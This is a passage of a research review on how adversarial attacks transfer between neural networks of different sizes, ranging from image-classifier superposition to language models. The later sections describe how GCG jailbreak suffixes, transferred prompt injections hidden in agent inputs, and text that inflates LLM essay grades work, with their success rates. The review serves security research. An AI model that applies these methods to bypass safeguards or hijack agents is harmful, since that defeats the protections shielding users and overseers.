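Adversarial examples from both one-step and multi-step attacks transferred much less between the decorrelated networks. The convolutional networks' accuracy on unaltered digits rose from 94.5% to 95.4%, so lower accuracy cannot explain the drop in transfer. Transfer fell less at large perturbation budgets.

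This is good evidence that attacks transfer less between networks with different features, but both networks in each pair were the same size. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that high-capacity networks have more weakly correlated features, which would explain why attacks transfer less between them. They did not test this. Their closest experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, with two parallel pathways. Sharing fewer layers reliably reduced transfer between the pathways, but making them wider or deeper did not.

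Results for larger networks conflict. *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) reports that, among large convolutional networks, attacks generally transfer better between networks with more similar features. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent relation across 20 image classifiers. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, from 0 to 1. Their scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which left little variation to compare with transfer success, and their reported success rates are doubtful.

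Klause and Bunzel found that two networks' features were less similar when the networks differed more in number of layers. If similar features increase transfer, attacks made on a small surrogate should transfer poorly to a large target partly because the two differ in depth. The same target would then be easier to fool with attacks made on another deep network, which does not follow from the feature-diversity argument.

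### Whether the remaining features preserve the answer

The 512-neuron network could lose about four fifths of its last-layer neurons and still label its training images correctly, which seems to support the third premise. But an attack can reverse a neuron's contribution to the output, while silencing the neuron only removes it.

An attack can also activate features that provide false evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) counted active features in ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the last stage of the network, unaltered images activated 126 features on average, while images altered by a multi-step white-box attack activated 351. A one-step attack barely changed the number. A larger set of features may therefore give an attacker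 more to exploit, as well as giving the network more evidence.

None of these studies reports how many features survive a transferred perturbation in small and large targets, which is the evidence the argument most needs.

### Superposition

Counting features also ignores how a network stores them. A layer with m neurons has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than m features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review its theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each input contains only a few of them.

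Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the second feature is present, at a strength of 1, reading along the first feature's direction gives cos 120° = −0.5 instead of 0. This false reading is called interference. A network can learn to ignore small or negative readings, but an attacker can activate many features at once so that their interference adds up.

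A short calculation shows how width matters. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, a 2025 study of why larger models have lower losses, explains that well-spread feature directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. Suppose N other features each overlap a chosen feature by this amount. An attacker with a budget of length ε can change each of them by ε/√N, choosing the signs so that every effect adds to the false reading:

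$$N\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{N}{m}}$$

With 100 other features in 25 dimensions, the false reading is 2ε. Widening the layer to 100 dimensions halves it to ε, but the false reading returns to 2ε if the number of other features also rises to 400. In this calculation, vulnerability depends on the number of features per dimension. Extra features make the network easier to attack unless its width grows with them, which is the opposite of their effect in the vote.

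*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the vulnerability of very small networks to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### The best attack on overlapping features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation exploits interference most effectively. In their artificial task, each input contains k groups of numbers, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A network compresses the input x to m numbers, h, and then calculates a score for each class:

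$$h = W_e x, \qquad z = W_d h$$

If m is smaller than k, the directions for the k classes have to overlap. Let w_a be the row of W_d that scores class a. An attacker who wants to turn class a into class b needs to raise the difference between their scores, which a perturbation δ changes by (w_b − w_a) · W_e δ. As in the gradient-alignment account, the dot product is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient:

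$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_b-w_a)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_b-w_a)\rVert}$$

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

The formula explains gradient alignment in these networks because the arrangement of class directions determines the gradient. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. Both place class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). One places class 3 at (1, 1)/√2, and the other at (1, −1)/√2.

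When each class has one input number, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs in proportion to (−1, 1, 0) in one network and (−1, 1, −√2) in the other. The cosine between these directions is 0.71, so a transferred attack changes the score difference by 71% as much as a white-box attack does. The networks have the same size and rank, so we could not have predicted this loss from size or rank.

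### Removing the interference

When m equals k, the network can give every class its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In this case, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing which group had the largest sum.

They also varied the number of classes per dimension at two widths. The table gives accuracy under white-box attack.

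| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply along each row as the classes become more crowded. At the same crowding, the wider network is more robust in every column except the first. The most useful comparison for model size keeps the number of classes roughly constant, and there accuracy under attack rises from 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions to 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. A wider network that has little more to store is therefore much harder to attack on this task.

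Stevinson and colleagues note that larger models need sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries, which suggests that the number of features grows with model size. They conjecture that interference between features persists in large models, so real targets may not become safer as they get wider.

### Similar geometry and transfer

To study transfer, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks of the same size from different random starting weights. They varied how often the inputs for different classes were active together. In one version the classes were uncorrelated, in another they came in correlated pairs, and in a third each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a fixed circle.

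| Correlation in the data | Similarity of geometry | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circle | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity between two networks is measured here by listing the angles between class directions in each network and correlating the two lists, using six classes in two dimensions. Features that are often active together would often interfere if their directions were close, so training pushes those directions apart. Strong correlations between features leave only one good arrangement, and every network learns it. If the features are uncorrelated, many arrangements are equally good, and a perturbation that exploits one usually fails on another.

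The rise from 5% to 98% is far larger than any size effect in the image experiments. But the data changed along with the geometry, so another property of the correlated data may have contributed.

Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, because the rotated network computes exactly the same function. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes the same point and adds that an attack on the internal activations, unlike one on the input, would probably fail after such a rotation. The proof does not cover networks whose geometry is only similar, so the evidence for those comes from the experiment.

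### Bottlenecks in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The table shows how three measurements changed as they widened this bottleneck. Interference is the average absolute cosine between class directions. Attack prediction is the correlation between the changes in class scores that the geometry predicts and the changes that successful attacks cause, excluding the original and final classes. Consistency is how similar the geometry is across models trained from different random starting weights.

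| Bottleneck dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, interference | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, attack prediction | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, interference | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, attack prediction | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

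On both datasets, a tighter bottleneck increased interference and made the attacks easier to predict from the geometry. The tightest CIFAR-10 bottleneck also cut the transformer's accuracy on unaltered images to about 58%. But attacks on ResNet-50 also became easier to predict as the bottleneck tightened, even though its accuracy stayed above 94%, so poor accuracy does not explain the trend.

However, widening the bottleneck did little to improve robustness. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the CIFAR-10 transformer's accuracy under attack was 11.5% at the tightest bottleneck and 13.8% at the widest. Accuracy on unaltered images was much higher at the widest, so the attack caused errors on about 80% of the images the tight network had classified correctly and about 85% of those the wide one had. Reducing interference in the final layer was evidently not enough to make the classifier robust.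 The attack may have exploited interference in earlier layers or a different weakness.

Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and they suggest that superposition may be the dominant weakness only where capacity is limited. They also do not report transfer rates between the vision transformers, so the evidence linking shared geometry to transfer comes only from the artificial task.

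The amount of interference can also vary between networks of the same size. In transformers without an added bottleneck, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, out of 384, and attack prediction rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Regularization can therefore crowd a network's class directions without changing its size, even though it made Demontis and colleagues' digit classifier harder to attack.

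### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability by changing each in turn. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Across 30 networks, they varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Networks with rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable to attack.

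Adversarial training on the same kinds of data then reduced both the number of features per dimension and the vulnerability. In these networks, changing either superposition or robustness altered the other.

The number of features per dimension did not fully predict vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, as in Stevinson and colleagues' three-class example.

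For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but could not directly vary superposition. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the internal activity of more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training may instead make the activity less varied and therefore easier to reconstruct. The experiments measured vulnerability to direct attack and did not test transfer.

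### Two effects of width

If the number of features grows more slowly than the width, a wider target's features would interfere less with each other. Its scores would then respond less to a perturbation from any surrogate, making it harder to fool. Width could also affect how similar the target's geometry is to the surrogate's. Similar geometry makes the surrogate's perturbation point in a direction that also works on the target, but greater width could increase or reduce that similarity.

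In the vision transformers, the effect of bottleneck width on similarity varied by dataset. As the bottleneck widened, consistency fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10, which would reduce transfer between wide networks. It barely changed on CIFAR-100, and it rose from 0.90 to 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All these comparisons are between networks of equal width, so they do not show how well an attack from a narrow network would transfer to a wide one.

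Pre-training can matter more than width. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pre-trained on 14 million images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of its class directions varied randomly between runs. They explain that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 have similar geometry because they confuse the same pairs of classes. A network that confuses almost no classes has no such pattern to shape its geometry. If this holds more widely, attacks should transfer less well between highly capable classifiers.

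### Whether capable models become more alike

By contrast, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models become more alike as they become larger and more capable. They compared 78 vision models by finding each image's nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation and counting how many neighbours each pair of models shared. Models that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another.

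Huh and colleagues offer two reasons why larger models' representations might agree more. If there is a best representation for a task, a larger model is more likely to reach it. Larger networks may also have a stronger bias towards simple solutions, which would leave fewer solutions for them to settle on. But agreement between vision and language models remained low, rising with capability to only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

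Mistakes may converge too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so they corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is what that probability would be if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each assign probability 0.8 to the correct option on questions with five options. They would agree by chance with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/4 = 0.65. If they actually agree with probability 0.79, κ is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

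If capable models also share their adversarial weaknesses, attacks should transfer better between two large models than between two small ones. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) gives some support for inferring transfer from internal similarity, since it relates a similar measure of shared neighbours to the transfer of prompts that bypass language models' safeguards. But Goel and colleagues measured ordinary mistakes, and Huh and colleagues used unaltered images. Two models can be similar on both measures and still respond differently to a perturbation.

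The evidence for convergence also depends on how similarity is measured. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that model size can inflate similarity scores. Correcting for this removed most of the upward trend in overall similarity. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs were neighbours, but not about the distances between them. In Stevinson and colleagues' formula, the best attack depends on the exact overlaps between feature directions, so agreement about neighbours alone is a weak basis for predicting shared attacks.

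Large networks could both converge, becoming more similar to each other, and be more resistant as targets. On ImageNet, larger targets were harder to fool even when the surrogate was large, so any extra similarity between large networks did not outweigh their resistance. Mądry and colleagues' results for ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks fit convergence better. Under a one-step attack, the wide target held up slightly better than the simple target against the simple surrogate, but worse against the wide surrogate. If the wide target's resistance came only from having more features or less interference, it should have held up better against both surrogates.

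## How the explanations fare on language models

Among language models, a target's safety training and family seem to affect transfer more than its size does. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Researchers have tested only parts of the four explanations on language models, and gradient alignment carries over poorly from images to text.

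### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only swap one token for another, not change it slightly like a pixel. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, so a swap replaces one embedding with another. The two are often too far apart for the straight-line approximation behind gradient alignment to be accurate. The standard white-box attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps and then calculates the actual loss for each.

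Models with different vocabularies also split the same text into different tokens. Their input gradients then have different entries, so the cosine between them can't be calculated without a way to match the tokens. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) varied several factors in older text classifiers and found that the method of splitting text affected transfer most, followed by architecture, embedding type, and lastly capacity.

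A written answer is also harder to score than a label. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same kind of attack on Qwen2.5-0.5B in two ways. The success rate was 93.3% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 62.6% when they counted only answers that GPT-4o judged harmful.

Safety training complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. Two models from one family may have had different amounts of it, and the larger one may learn more from the same amount. Wu and colleagues could vary the depth of their digit networks while keeping the training the same, but few researchers studying chat models can do that.

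### Direct attacks by model size

A target that resists transferred attacks may simply resist all attacks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured this general resistance in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by attacking models directly. They trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked each one with GCG, counting only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

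Size alone does not reliably make a language model harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed.

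The pattern was much clearer in the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had undergone safety training and became steadily harder to jailbreak from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues credit safety training, because in their adversarial training experiments larger classifiers needed fewer examples to become robust. Differences in margin may also have contributed. Before any attack, the smallest chat model refused only 56% of the harmful questions, while the largest refused 98%. The success rates exclude questions that a model answered without an attack, but a model that refuses only about half of the harmful questions is probably close to answering some of those it refuses.

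Tan and colleagues found an even steeper decline. GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, as judged by GPT-4o. They suggest that larger models have more complicated losses, which make good attacks harder to find. But they did not measure the shape of the loss, and the three models come from three developers, so differences in safety training could also explain the results. They also kept the attacks short to save computing time.

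If transfer were counted over all prompts, GPT-OSS-20B would look like a poor surrogate because so few of these attacks worked on it, even if the ones that worked transferred well. But larger models do not always need longer attacks. Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia models needed more steps to reach a given success rate, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number.

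The target's robustness can also hide differences between surrogates. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defenses, reports that several attacks succeeded more often on the target than on the surrogate used to build them. The review suggests that this happens when the surrogate is more capable or has stronger safeguards. Dividing each transferred success rate by the direct one, as Demontis and colleagues did with error rates, would help account for this.

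### Prompt injections from one small model

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested attacks from one small model on much larger ones. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. It succeeds if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted, which the researchers verified by checking what the agent had done.

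The study used GCG to optimize injections on Qwen3-4B, then tested them unchanged on seven other models, including commercial ones from 2025. Some injections were optimized for a single task and others to work across many. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | Tailored to one task | Optimized for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
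| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The test included only injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, so the low rates on other models cannot be explained by injections that failed completely on the surrogate. This selection also raises the surrogate's rates, which makes the drop to the other Qwen models look larger.

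Within the Qwen family, attack success fell only modestly from 32 to 235 billion parameters. The size comparison is also ambiguous, because Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Qwen3-32B. Success fell much more when the target was another developer's model, staying below 2% even on GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

Family therefore mattered more than size in this test, but the models from other developers also had different safeguards. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly with another method, which needs only the target's answers. This attack succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5's own robustness probably explains much of the failure to transfer.

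A weak model may also resist an injection because it lacks the skill to carry out the attacker's instructions. This may explain why Gemma3-4B was harder to attack directly than Qwen3-4B, since it was also worse at the user's ordinary tasks.

A test needs less protected targets from other developers to separate the effect of model family from that of safeguards. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) included several when it tested GCG jailbreaks across about 20 open models, most with around 7 billion parameters. In the full grid, Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 gave harmful answers at most 1% of the time, whichever model supplied the attack, while NeuralChat did so 60% to 82% of the time. Even attacks built directly on Llama-3-8B succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 77% for Mistral-7B.

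For Mistral-7B as a target, the surrogate's family made almost no difference. Jailbreaks from six related models succeeded 36% of the time on average, compared with 34% for those from 13 other models. Some of these successes may not be transfer, because Mistral-7B might have answered those requests without an attack. Even so, the results suggest that safeguards account for much of the wide gap between Qwen and the commercial models.

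### Similar representations and shared jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared models across a much wider range of sizes in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*). They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Every model received the same 10,329 prompts, which combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests. Because the prompts were fixed, difficulty in optimizing an attack on a large model could not distort the comparison.

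Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, a prompt's strength and success are

$$\text{strength}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j,\qquad \text{success}=\max_j s_j$$

If a prompt breaks the safeguards in only one of ten answers, and that answer scores 0.8 while the rest score 0, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8.

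For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted whether its success on the other would reach 0.5. Their score is the probability that a random prompt that reached this threshold on the second model was stronger on the first than a random prompt that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the scores from both directions.

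They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity at the last token, about 80% of the way through its layers. They then linked the prompt to the 100 others with the closest activity. If G_A and G_B are the two models' sets of links, their similarity is

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

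The numerator counts the links that both models have, and the denominator counts the links that at least one has. If the models share 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two unrelated sets of links would give about 0.005. The measure works for models with different numbers of internal dimensions because it compares only which prompts are neighbours. Huh and colleagues used a similar measure to argue that capable models converge.

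An attack's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. In a further experiment, making two models more similar increased transfer between them, which suggests that similarity is at least partly a cause of transfer.

The relation was tighter when both models had at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers conclude that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the models are that large. Of the 15 distinct pairs they form, four are within a family, and three of those four are pairs of 70-billion-parameter Llamas. A few closely related models could therefore produce much of the trend. The relation may also be weaker among small models because a jailbreak can fail when the model does not understand it.

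This analysis cannot show whether a small or large surrogate is better, because averaging the two directions removes any asymmetry. Its score is also not a transfer rate. The score can be near 1 even if only ten prompts succeed on a target with strong safeguards, provided those ten were among the strongest on the other model.

That difference helps reconcile the results with those of Wertheizer and colleagues, who compared similarity with actual transfer rates. They measured similarity with CKA, the score Klause and Bunzel used for image classifiers. Its correlation with transfer was +0.91 within families but −0.34 across families. A target's safeguards change the transfer rate even if they do not change which prompts work best, so transfer can still be low between similar models from different families.

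The strong correlation within families may also reflect differences in safeguards. Of the 26 pairs, 15 are pairs of Mistral models, which are nearly identical to one another by this measure, and ten are from a group around Llama, which are less alike. Several Mistral models are also easy to jailbreak, while Llama-3-8B is almost immune. The difference between the two groups could therefore produce part of the correlation. The calculation leaves out Hermes-2, a Mistral model that did not fit the pattern. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78.

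### Movement away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model when a transferred jailbreak works. They used GCG to create 10,000 suffixes (strings of text added to the end of a request) on each of four models. They mainly tested whether a suffix optimized for one request worked on other requests to the same model. In a smaller test, they tried suffixes on another model.

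Following earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, they calculated a refusal direction, v, by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes it refuse more. If a is the activity for a harmful request and a′ is the activity after adding the suffix, the suffix push is

$$\text{push}=a\cdot v-a'\cdot v$$

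They also measured the sideways shift, which is how far the suffix moved the activity at right angles to v. If v is (1, 0) and the suffix moves the activity from (5, 1) to (2, 4), the push and the sideways shift are both 3. Their third measure, refusal connectivity, is a · v, which is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before any suffix is added.

The table shows how each quantity relates to success when the others are at their average values. A positive number means a higher value goes with more success.

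| Test | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Within Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Within Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Within Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| From Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |

Every relation is statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity within Llama-3.2-1B. In the test between models, a push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. The meaning of a request mattered much less, since the similarity between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success within each model.

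The push away from refusal is a good description of how these jailbreaks work, but it is nearly the same as the outcome it predicts, which is that the model refuses less. The regression therefore doesn't explain why a suffix built on one model has this effect on another.

It is also weak evidence about size, because the four models differ in design and training. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B transferred to Qwen2.5-3B more often than the reverse. Llama-3.2-1B was also harder to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so the difference could come from its greater resistance as a target rather than from an advantage of smaller surrogates. Too few attacks from Qwen to Llama succeeded for any relation to be significant.

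### Which explanations carry over

Of the explanations, gradient alignment has the weakest support on text. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with a version that picked its candidate swaps at random. On two groups of tasks, the random version succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 33% of the time and the gradient-guided version about 25%. If a model's gradient gives little help in attacking that model, its alignment with another model's gradient is unlikely to explain much about transfer. Similarity between the models' losses could still matter, because the random version also kept swaps that lowered the attack's loss, and the same swaps may lower the loss on both models.

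The argument that perturbations overfit to the surrogate rests mostly on analogy. In the prompt-injection tests, injections tailored to one task kept 40% of their original success when moved to Qwen3-32B, while those optimized for many tasks kept 76%. Optimizing across tasks may make injections depend less on the surrogate's quirks, as averaging noisy gradients does for image perturbations. But this comparison uses only one surrogate, so it does not show that larger surrogates overfit more.

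Evidence from models that read both images and text suggests instead that larger surrogates may help. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its attacks transferred poorly to commercial models, partly because its surrogate was small. A better test would optimize attacks equally well on several sizes of one model family and try them all on the same target.

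The shared-features explanation has better support. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) used Llama-3.1-8B to build text that raised the grades language models gave to essays. The text also worked on other models, including Google's Gemini. They traced much of the effect to one word, and the models' response to that word to a format developers commonly use in training. A small change to the format greatly reduced the effect. The word resembles a non-robust feature, because models learned a similar response to it from similar training material. The task was grading, so safety training cannot explain the result.

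For jailbreaks, *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) also reports that adversarial suffixes can contain meaningful features. This finding and the similarity results support the view that models share weaknesses because they process text in similar ways. As with images, this view alone does not predict that model size affects transfer.

The idea that larger targets have more diverse features is plausible but untested. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions inside a model that control refusal independently, so an attack that suppresses one might leave the others working. But different directions can have similar effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), the directions for 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering a model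 along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

The mixed results for Pythia count against the idea that size alone makes a model robust, but they come from direct attacks, which can target all of a model's features at once, whereas a transferred attack might miss some. Testing the explanation would require counting how many refusal directions the same transferred attack leaves intact in small and large models with comparable safety training.
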